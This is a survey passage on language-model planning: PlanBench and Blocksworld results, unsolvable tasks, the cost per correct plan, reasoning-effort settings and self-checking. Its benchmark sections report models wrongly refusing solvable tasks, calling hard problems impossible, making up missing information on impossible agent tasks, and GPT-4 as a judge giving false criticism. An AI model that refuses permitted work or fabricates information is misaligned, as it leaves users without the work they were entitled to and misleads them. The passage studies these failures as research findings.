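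Newer results on PlanBench's obfuscated Blocksworld tasks vary widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, later updated with newer models) reports 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5.4, both without a planner. Across four PlanBench domains, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become this much worse at planning. A more plausible explanation is that GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning, in which case the gap reflects effort settings more than differences between the models. The numbers are also rougher than those of Corrêa and colleagues, since each domain had only 50 problems and a language model graded the plans by comparing them with a reference answer.

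*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld tasks and counted its reasoning tokens. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest possible plan, regardless of the plan's length. In the summaries of its reasoning, it found the block it needed, listed the blocks on top of it, and cleared them one at a time. Both observations fit a model that works through a procedure. They are weaker evidence about whether it searches, because this procedure never requires it to back out of a bad choice. Corrêa and colleagues similarly found that Gemini's Blocksworld reasoning often followed a procedure of unstacking everything and starting again.

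Part of the dispute is about what "planning" means, which no benchmark will settle. Kambhampati counts a good shortcut as reasoning only if the solver can also establish from first principles that the answer is right. Corrêa and colleagues ask whether a model produces valid plans for new and varied tasks. By their standard, the best models can plan, and the claim that language models fail at even simple planning tasks is out of date.

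Kambhampati advised having a sound verifier check every plan, and the new results give no reason to drop that advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. When a classical planner fails, it usually runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, so the user knows it failed. A language model can't guarantee that its plan is valid, and it may return a complete and convincing plan that fails partway through.

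### Shortest plans

None of the results so far required a model to find the shortest plan. Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Planning Abilities of OpenAI's O1 Models* that o1-preview often included unnecessary actions. Unstacking everything is also wasteful, because it takes apart towers that were already correct.

Bohnet and colleagues tested this directly. In their main set of tasks, the model has to build one tower from *k* blocks, each buried in a different tower, with *k* running from 4 to 220. Every block on top of a needed one has to go to the table, which takes two actions. Each needed block except the bottom one then takes two more actions to stack. If *d* is the total number of blocks in the way, the shortest plan has

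2*d* + 2(*k* − 1)

steps. With three needed blocks under four, two and five others, this comes to 22 + 4 = 26.

Gemini 3 Pro gave a valid plan for about 58% of these tasks and a shortest plan for 21%. The researchers then put two needed blocks in each tower, so that the order of digging mattered. The share of valid plans stayed the same, but the model found a shortest plan for only 10% of the tasks, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says the models track the optimal length with "near-perfect precision".

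The paper also reports that Gemini solved tasks with far more needed blocks than the classical planners could handle. LAMA reached its limit at about 25 needed blocks, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved no tasks. But the planners had only 60 seconds per task, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. The main set is also an easy case of optimal planning. It lacks the mutual blocking that makes finding shortest plans NP-hard in Blocksworld, and a short program that followed the formula would solve every task. For optimal planning in general, Corrêa and colleagues still see a decisive advantage for classical planners.

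### Tasks that have no plan

All 360 competition tasks had a solution, so they don't test whether a model can recognize an unsolvable task. Recognizing one can be harder than finding a plan, because a solver has to rule out every possible sequence of actions instead of finding one that works. It can do this by searching every reachable state or by finding an argument that covers every sequence.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on unsolvable problems in 2024. They took 100 of the small Blocksworld tasks and added a condition to each goal that made it impossible, just as A cannot be on B while B is on A. The model correctly identified 27 as impossible. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, which the researchers counted as wrong, and for the other 54 it gave a full plan that could not work. Anyone reading the goals carefully would have seen most of the contradictions,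 so the model seems to have treated the tasks as solvable by default.

On the ordinary tasks, o1-preview never called a solvable task impossible. When random strings replaced the names, it recognised 16% of the unsolvable tasks and wrongly rejected 11.5% of the solvable ones. It was only about 1.4 times as likely to call an unsolvable task impossible as a solvable one, so the user learned very little from such an answer. Goebel and Zips also saw the full o1 sometimes conclude, after reasoning, that a competition problem had no solution.

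Formal tests from 2026 do not yet cover the newest models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) described 50 tasks in plain English, ten of them unsolvable, and kept a PDDL version of each for checking. It used older conventional models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, because it was testing prompting methods designed for such models. The models recognised the problem in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (8.9%), although the prompts explained how to report it. More than a third of these successes came from one task in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models wrongly called a task impossible once.

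*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on impossible tasks that were less strictly defined. It took 100 tasks for AI agents, which act by calling software tools, and made each impossible in four ways: adding a contradictory requirement, leaving out necessary information, removing a tool, or withholding an image that the task depended on. The right response was to refuse, and the table shows how often three of the twelve models did.

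| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |

All three models detected most of the contradictions. These are the closest match to the impossible Blocksworld goals, so there has probably been progress since o1-preview. The models were much less reliable when information was missing, and they often made it up. The comparison with Blocksworld is loose, because a language model judged the answers and the models could sometimes guess the missing information.

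*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) also removed tools, choosing ones that several different agent systems had all used to complete a task. Some of the nine models it tested were poor at noticing that a task had become impossible, and the worst carried on with such tasks 73.9% of the time. Human checkers agreed with the "impossible" label in about 94% of cases, so a few of these tasks may still have been solvable.

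A high rate of recognizing unsolvable problems can also be misleading. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models, including GPT-5.2, on problems about people's preferences, some of which have no solution. Some models scored well on the impossible cases only because they tended to call any hard-looking problem impossible. Most did far worse when the prompt didn't explicitly offer "no solution" as an answer. A test of unsolvable tasks therefore needs to include solvable ones of similar difficulty, and the result may still depend on how the prompt asks for an answer.

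More reasoning may not be enough to fix models' planning failures. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,040 questions about parts of planning, such as whether an action is possible now, what the state will be after it, and whether a given fact can ever become true. They then fitted statistical models that explained the right and wrong answers by one or more underlying abilities. The statistical model with two abilities best balanced fit and simplicity, and strength in one ability could not make up for weakness in the other.

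One of these abilities, following individual steps, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The other, judging what is reachable and which facts must hold at some point in every plan, hardly improved, even when the models kept written lists of visited states and dead ends. Recognising an unsolvable task depends on this second ability. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so much larger reasoning models may not share the weakness.

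## What a plan costs when it is bought by the query

A classical planner takes a lot of work to set up but costs almost nothing to run. Someone who knows PDDL has to write the domain file and revise it whenever the rules of the job change. Each new task then needs only a task file, which software can often generate from records an organisation already keeps. Valmeekam and colleagues ran Fast Downward on a personal computer, where it averaged 0.265 seconds per Blocksworld task, and they described the cost as "essentially free".

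A reasoning model needs no such preparation. The user describes the task in ordinary language and pays for each answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, write the bill for one query as

*c* = *p*ᵢₙ × *n*ᵢₙ + *p*ₒᵤₜ × *n*ₒᵤₜ,

where *n*ᵢₙ and *n*ₒᵤₜ are the numbers of input and output tokens and *p*ᵢₙ and *p*ₒᵤₜ are the prices per token. The output tokens include the reasoning tokens. At the end of February 2026, Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A query with 5,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens would then have cost 1 cent for the input and 36 cents for the output.

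An organisation can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which turns the price per query back into a fixed cost. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), who work for Lenovo, which sells servers, estimate that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs $1.013 million over five years, including power and maintenance, or about 38 cents a minute. Most of that money is spent whether or not the server is busy, so at a tenth of full use each token costs nearly ten times as much. Few people who only need plans could keep such a server busy.

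### Cost per correct plan

The price of a query understates what a correct plan costs, because the user also pays for the wrong plans. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one correct plan, for an average cost of *c*/*p*. Some researchers call this the cost of pass.

Valmeekam and colleagues published prices alongside their 2024 results on the 600 small Blocksworld tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 tasks and solved 97.8% of them, which works out to about $0.43 per correct plan. GPT-4o cost $0.65 per 100 tasks and solved 35.5%, or about $0.02 per correct plan.

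| Model | Price per 100 tasks | Tasks solved | Cost per correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.02 | 8.8% | 0.2 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.44 | 54.8% | 0.8 cents |
| GPT-4o | $0.65 | 35.5% | 1.8 cents |
| Claude 3 Opus | $1.70 | 59.3% | 2.9 cents |
| GPT-4 | $1.80 | 35.0% | 5.1 cents |
| o1-mini | $3.69 | 56.7% | 6.5 cents |
| o1-preview | $42.12 | 97.8% | 43 cents |

By this measure, the two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, look like poor value. A correct plan from o1-preview cost more than twenty times as much as one from GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini, which solved about one task in eleven, produced the cheapest correct plans.

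The last column assumes that identifying the correct plans costs nothing. GPT-4o produces an average of 2.8 plans for each correct one, and the user has to find out which it is. If each check costs *v*, the cost per correct plan becomes (*c* + *v*)/*p*. When a check costs $1, a correct plan costs $1.45 from o1-preview and $2.84 from GPT-4o. The two models cost the same per correct plan when a check costs about 23 cents. At the mean US wage of $33.54 an hour, that pays for 25 seconds of a person's time, which is short for reading a plan with a dozen steps.

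VAL checks plans for free, but it needs the same two PDDL files as a classical planner. Anyone who can run VAL on GPT-4o's plans can also run Fast Downward, which solved all 600 tasks. Buying many cheap plans and testing them makes sense mainly where plans can be checked but a planner doesn't help, such as when plans are tested in a simulator or when the planner runs out of time. The competition tasks in Spanner, where GPT-5 did much better than LAMA, are examples of the planner running out of time.

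Some users act on the first plan they get without checking it. They pay *c* for the plan and lose an amount *L* whenever it is wrong, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*. At 2024 prices, o1-preview becomes the better choice once a wrong plan costs more than about 67 cents. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar calculation for hard questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. On average, reasoning models were worth their price on these questions once a mistake cost more than $0.20. Adding a charge for waiting time of up to $5 a minute raised the threshold to about $10, and a charge of $10 a minute raised it to $100. Most mistakes that matter in business cost more than that, and when someone will actually carry out the plan, the query price is often the smallest part of the total cost.

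As with repeated sampling, the average success rate can hide tasks that a model almost never solves. Suppose that GPT-4o solved half the tasks 70% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its average would still be 35.5%, but a correct plan would cost 0.9 cents for the easy half and 65 cents for the hard half. The average would be 33 cents, eighteen times the figure in the table. A user can't tell from repeated failures whether a task is hard for the model or impossible, so any loop of this kind needs a spending limit. The money spent on abandoned tasks should then be counted in the cost of the successful ones.

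A correct plan also costs more on harder tasks, because each query costs more and fewer queries succeed. On the obfuscated Blocksworld tasks, o1-preview took about twice as long per task and solved 52.8%. If its price rose in proportion to the time, a correct plan cost about $1.65. On the larger tasks with ordinary names it solved 23.6%, so a correct plan cost at least $1.78, even if the price per query was the same as on the smaller ones. Valmeekam and colleagues spent $1,897.55 on their o1 experiments in less than a week.

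The figures in Corrêa and colleagues' study give a rough upper limit on the cost of solving the hard competition tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write at most 65,536 tokens per task, which would have cost 79 cents at Google's February 2026 price. It solved 245 of 360 tasks, so each correct plan cost at most about $1.16 in output tokens on average, counting failed attempts. Most attempts presumably cost less, since the model only sometimes reached the token limit.

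### When a formal model pays for itself

Let *F* be the cost of writing a formal model, *k* the cost per correct plan from a reasoning model, and *m* the cost of running the planner once. The formal model pays for itself after

*N* = *F* / (*k* − *m*)

plans. The planner's running cost is close to zero, so *N* is roughly *F*/*k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist needs twenty hours at $100 an hour to write and test the domain file. Then *F* is $2,000, and at o1-preview's 43 cents per correct plan, the break-even point is about 4,600 plans. A depot that needs 50 plans a day would get there in three months, but someone planning a single office move never would. The break-even point is proportional to the assumed cost, so a domain that takes ten times as long to model would need about 46,000 plans.

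This comparison favors the reasoning model because it leaves out the cost of checking its plans. If each check costs $1, the cost per correct plan rises to $1.45 and the break-even point falls to about 1,400. But the formula also favors the planner by assuming that it can solve the tasks. On some of the competition domains, it would have failed on more than half of them.

The two approaches can be combined. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that conventional language models are good at translating between formats, so a cheap model can turn a written description into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical planner. This lowers *F*, although someone still has to check that the files describe the real job. For tasks without a simple PDDL description, they suggest running a small, fast model in a loop with a sound verifier. In earlier tests, such a loop solved 82% of a subset of their Blocksworld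 tasks.

### Why the bill is hard to predict

All these calculations assume that the price per query is known. With a reasoning model, however, the user knows only the price per token beforehand and learns the number of tokens after the query has run.

Chen and colleagues compared the listed prices of eight reasoning models with what the models cost to run on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more. The first version of the study covered nine kinds of task, mostly answering single questions, and found such reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). The later version added agents, which can differ tenfold in how many turns they take as well as in how much they write per turn.

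A model with a lower listed price can cost more to use because it generates more reasoning tokens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved an AIME problem about a lottery, using nearly the same method and giving final answers of nearly the same length. But GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. GPT-5.2's output cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million tokens, while Gemini's cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million. Over all nine kinds of task in the first version, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527, although GPT-5.2's listed price was four and a half times as high.

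To test whether reasoning tokens caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill with those tokens priced at zero. The average number of reversals per task type fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 possible pairs.

The study's most extreme case, in which the model with the lower list price cost 28 times as much, is less informative because it compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran with extended thinking switched off. The study also compares total bills rather than costs per correct answer, so a model that cost more may also have solved more problems. Its results show that list prices are a poor guide to spending, but not which model is better value.

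The cost of a query varies even when the model and the question stay the same. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 AIME problems to three models six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini, compared with at most 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

This limits how well anyone can forecast the price of a single query. Chen and colleagues tried three simple forecasts: the model's average cost, a line fitted to prompt length, and the average cost of the five most similar past questions. Prompt length barely helped. Using similar questions cut the typical error by 23%, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro even this method explained less than 1% of the variation in cost. A better method might do more, but it could not remove the variation between identical runs.

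Large batches are easier to budget for because high and low bills partly cancel out, but they do so slowly. For some models, the standard deviation of the cost per query was more than twice the mean. For such a model, the average cost estimated from a trial of 100 queries is typically off by about 20%, and reducing the error to 5% takes about 1,600 queries. Chen and colleagues recommend running such trials on a sample of the user's own work, and they ask providers to report the cost of each request.

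### Falling prices

A plan of a given quality will probably cost much less in a year than it does today. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains the method, which was to find the cheapest way, at each date, to reach a given score on one of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, the sciences and games of skill such as chess. The measure therefore includes both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each token.

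In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was an OpenAI model that cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the drop at roughly 725-fold, far more than the drop of about 47-fold that the average rate of decline would have produced.

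Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI estimated earlier that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Erol and colleagues' finding that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on a harder set. None of these benchmarks tested planning, so its cost could be falling at almost any rate within this range.

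If the 13-fold rate did apply to planning, the break-even point for the $2,000 domain file would rise from 4,600 plans to about 60,000 in a year. An organisation deciding whether to build a formal model should then compare its cost with next year's query prices as well as today's. The fixed cost may also fall if language models write much of the PDDL.

The fall in cost is for a fixed level of performance, so it does little for users who always buy the newest model and let it think without limit. Wani and colleagues cite a cost of more than $2,700 to run a single reasoning model through the standard benchmarks. How much users save depends partly on the effort setting they choose.

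### What a higher effort setting buys

In 2026, Sun and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this choice. They tested eight models on four benchmarks, varying only the effort setting. AIME 2026, in mathematics, and GPQA Diamond, in science, consist of single questions. The other two benchmarks are for agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software, of which the team used 44. None of the four benchmarks uses PDDL, although the agent tasks do require planning in the everyday sense.

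The table gives the success rates of six of the models at low effort and at the highest setting tested.

| Model | AIME, low → top | Terminal-Bench, low → top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 49.4% → 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 65.2% → 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 31.5% → 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 77.5% → 73.0% |
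| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3% → 95.3% | 56.2% → 69.7% |

Higher effort usually helped, and it helped most where low effort did badly. Each Terminal-Bench figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so Kimi K3's apparent four-task drop is little evidence of a real decline.

The last increase in reasoning effort tends to add the least accuracy per extra token. Wani and colleagues found that going from high to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.5's score on GPQA Diamond by 0.3 percentage points, and their efficiency scores imply that this took over two-thirds more tokens. Planning is clearly a task where each step constrains the next, and they found that extra reasoning helps most on such tasks and least on tasks that mostly require recall.

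To measure waste, Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort could not have improved the success rate. These tasks cost up to 42 times as much at the highest setting as at the lowest, though ratios between about two and five were more common for agent tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on such tasks rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-Bench Pro it rose from $0.27 to $1.24, though part of the extra work was looking up existing fixes.

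The higher cost came partly from longer thinking and partly from more model calls. At the highest effort, GPT-5.6-sol used 28.4 calls per SWE-Bench Pro task instead of 14.7, and each call has to process the whole history of the task again. The charge for input tokens alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Extra calls can also make the "none" setting, which turns reasoning off, more expensive than low effort. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna used 21.5 calls on tasks that took 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much.

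Some of what the user pays for within a run is also unnecessary. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark passages in agents' work that only repeated known information or added padding. When they deleted such passages while the agent Kimi K3 was working, 41% to 46% of its reasoning disappeared and its success rate stayed about the same. In a related test, however, deletions after the first turn lowered success on one benchmark from 75.3% to 65.6%. Deleting passages also wouldn't cut users' bills by 40%, because the language model can mark a passage only after the agent has written it. The savings would have to come from models that learn not to write such passages.

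Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, a service whose buyers can't tell how much they needed even after receiving it. Car repairs are a common example. A user whose agent succeeds at the highest setting doesn't learn whether it would also have succeeded at the lowest.

### Successes lost at higher effort

Models can fail at higher effort on tasks they solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at their highest setting on at least one task they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort, it gained five tasks and lost eight. On GPQA, where each question got four attempts, Inkling gained 21 questions between low and medium effort but lost five, failing all four attempts on each of those five.

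These results are weak evidence that too much thinking makes models worse at some tasks, because a model that solves a task only some of the time will show apparent losses whatever the setting. Suppose twenty borderline tasks each have a 50% chance of success at both settings. One run at each setting will then show five gains and five losses on average, even though effort made no difference. GPT-5.6-sol's results changed on 13 tasks, split eight to five, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

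Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per effort setting, so they also examined DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four recorded runs at each setting. Losses still occurred when they counted a loss only if all four runs at the higher setting failed, but at "rates comparable to chance". They therefore report the losses as observed events and do not claim that higher effort made success on those tasks less likely.

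### Letting the model choose, or starting low

Ideally, users would pay for high effort only on tasks that need it. Sun and colleagues first had the models choose the effort setting. Each model read the task description, with a reminder that longer thinking costs more, and named the lowest setting it predicted would be enough, without attempting the task. Each choice cost only about a third of a cent, but the choices were not consistently better than picking a setting at random. These models seem to have difficulty judging how hard a task is from its description, at least when they have to answer quickly.

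The alternative is to increase reasoning only after a first attempt fails. In the policy that Sun and colleagues call naïve laddering, the model first tries the task at its lowest reasoning setting. If that attempt fails an external check, the model starts over at the highest setting, and the user pays for both attempts.

Trying low effort first and escalating to top effort only when it fails saves money if the low-effort attempts cost less in total than the top-effort runs they make unnecessary. Suppose a low-effort attempt costs $0.10, and top effort costs $0.40 on the tasks that low effort can solve and $1.00 on the rest. If low effort solves 75% of the tasks, escalation costs 0.10 + 0.25 × 1.00 = $0.35 per task, while always using top effort costs $0.55. If low effort solves only 20%, escalation costs $0.90 per task and always using top effort costs $0.88.

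Sun and colleagues found that escalation solved at least as many tasks as fixed top effort for every model on every benchmark, but their method guaranteed this. They reconstructed the policy from their recorded runs instead of running it live, and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the top-effort run had solved it. That total can't be smaller than the number solved at top effort alone, so the informative result is the cost.

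On the single-question benchmarks, escalation was cheaper for all eight models, with median savings of 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA. On a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, it was cheaper for seven of the eight, with a median saving of 15.5%. Results on Terminal-Bench were mixed. The table shows how the cost there changed compared with always using top effort, first counting only the provider's bill and then adding the user's waiting time, priced at the mean US wage.

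| Model | Change in the bill | Change with waiting time included |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash's bill rose by 88%, so its low-effort attempts must have cost at least 88% as much as its top-effort ones. GPT-5.6-sol's bill fell by 17.4% and its success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, so its cost per solved task fell by about 23%.

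A user's waiting time can easily cost more than the model's charges. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort setting, the average cost at the highest effort was $1.24 in charges, or $4.62 with waiting time included at an hourly wage. The higher figure assumes that the user sits idle while the agent works, which many people don't do. At the same wage, o1-preview's 40 seconds per Blocksworld task add 38 cents to a price of 42 cents.

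Escalation also has an advantage over a single top-effort run because it allows a second try. To separate the effect of retrying from that of effort, Sun and colleagues used the repeated DeepSWE runs to compare three policies, each with one retry after a failure. The table gives each policy's success rate and average cost per task. GLM-5.2 starts from its "high" setting because it has no lower one.

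| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

With a second try allowed in every case, starting at top effort solved the most tasks for all five models. Escalation cost less but solved fewer. The best policy depends on how much a solved task is worth, so the cost of each additional solved task is a better guide than the average cost per correct answer. For every model except GPT-5.6-luna, that average is lowest when both attempts use low effort, because the hard tasks go unsolved. For GPT-5.6-sol, moving from two low-effort attempts to escalation costs about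 $12 per extra task solved, and moving from escalation to two top-effort attempts costs about $73.

All the escalation figures assume a check that never errs. These reconstructions used the benchmarks' own scoring as the check, but ordinary users rarely have one as reliable, and the policy retries only the failures that the check detects. If low effort solves 75% of the tasks and the check accepts a quarter of the wrong answers, about 6% of all tasks end with a wrong answer that is never retried at the higher setting, however well the model performs there.

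## Experiments in which a model judges its own answers by reasoning alone

A user without a plan validator or a test suite can still ask the model whether its answer is right. In the experiments below, the model could not run code or look anything up. In the best-known results, from 2023 and 2024, self-checking often made answers worse. Later results are better, mainly on tasks where the model can check an answer against explicit rules.

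### GPT-4 as solver, judge and critic

Stechly and colleagues compared GPT-4's self-checking with sound verifiers on 100 tasks in each of four domains. These were Game of 24, graph colouring on small networks, Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, an obfuscated version of Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the solver uses ordinary arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, as in 4 × 6 × 1 × 1.

In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 solved the problem, judged its own answer and, if it rejected the answer, criticized it. Each new prompt contained all earlier attempts and criticisms. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved an answer or after 15 rounds.

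In the versions with a sound verifier, Stechly and colleagues varied the feedback given to the solver: only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. In the simplest version, plain sampling, GPT-4 received the original question again each time, with no history or criticism, until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

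| Method | Graph colouring | Game of 24 | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 16 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| Majority vote of 15 | 14 | 6 | 42 | 4 |
| Self-critique loop | 2 | 3 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 38 | 36 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 37 | 38 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | 34 | – | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, 15 plain samples | 40 | 28 | 68 | 9 |
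| Sound verifier, 25 plain samples | 44 | 42 | 72 | 14 |

Self-critique made results much worse in graph colouring and better in Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the model solved only two fewer tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The judge's error rates explain most of this pattern.

| Domain | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
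| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 began with 16 correct answers. As a judge, it approved only 4.2% of correct colourings, compared with 6.5% of wrong ones. At that rate it would approve fewer than one of the 16 on average, and the solver would replace the others with new guesses. GPT-4 also often gave false criticism, citing links that weren't in the network and misreporting the colours of points.

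GPT-4's verdicts sometimes contradicted its own calculations. When Stechly and colleagues showed it only expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled 79.1% as correct.

They concluded that the content of criticism matters much less than earlier work had claimed, and that most of the improvement comes from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier. Results in three of the four domains support this. Plain sampling did about as well as any kind of feedback, and it used far fewer tokens because the prompt didn't grow with every round. Blocksworld is an exception, which they don't discuss. Naming the first error raised the score there to 87%, compared with 60% for a bare rejection and 72% for 25 plain samples. With 100 tasks, those gaps are too large to be explained by chance, so GPT-4 could use accurate criticism of a plan, at least when VAL supplied it.

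In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in word problems. They asked models to answer, review the answer, and answer again. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell further, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

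Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction on the same questions. They had used the known answers to decide when the model should stop, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the known answers in this way, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%.

### Telling the judge how to check

The Blocksworld result depended heavily on the judge's instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a conventional Google model from 2024. They gave the judge the PDDL domain file and a three-step version of VAL's procedure to carry out in prose for each action.

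On PlanBench's 600 small Blocksworld tasks, self-checking raised the share of valid plans from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict. The same loop with VAL as judge reached 91.5%, so self-checking achieved nearly all of the possible gain. On an obfuscated version of the tasks, self-checking raised the share from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with VAL. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained more than 20 percentage points on the ordinary tasks.

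Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the judge's instructions and ran the loop on 1,000 tasks with up to seven blocks. The model's first plans were valid about 56% of the time in every version.

| What the judge was given | Valid plans after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Domain file, three-step procedure, order to check every action | 79.5% |
| Procedure and order to check every action | 74.4% |
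| Order to check every action | 64.0% |
| General request to verify the plan by chain of thought | 57.5% |

When the prompt asked Gemini 1.5 Pro only in general terms to check its plans, the gain was within the margin of error. Anyone who tried only that prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't check its own plans. Self-checking can therefore fail because of the instructions. This finding doesn't overturn the GPT-4 results, which came from a different model and different planning prompts.

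Most of the remaining errors were invalid plans that the judge accepted, and it rarely rejected a valid one. On tasks with up to seven blocks, the loop that used VAL had a larger lead, with 92.7% against 79.5% for self-critique without voting.

Newer models seem to need less guidance. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked GPT-5 at low effort to label plans from PlanBench as valid or invalid, and 99.59% of its labels were right, compared with 80.37% for GPT-4o. The published figures imply that GPT-4o rejected about 32% of the valid plans and accepted about 3% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5 made either mistake less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 was less accurate when it first translated the plans into a formal language for a model-checking program to judge. With this method, 95.89% of the verdicts were right, excluding the 7% of cases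 that produced no verdict.

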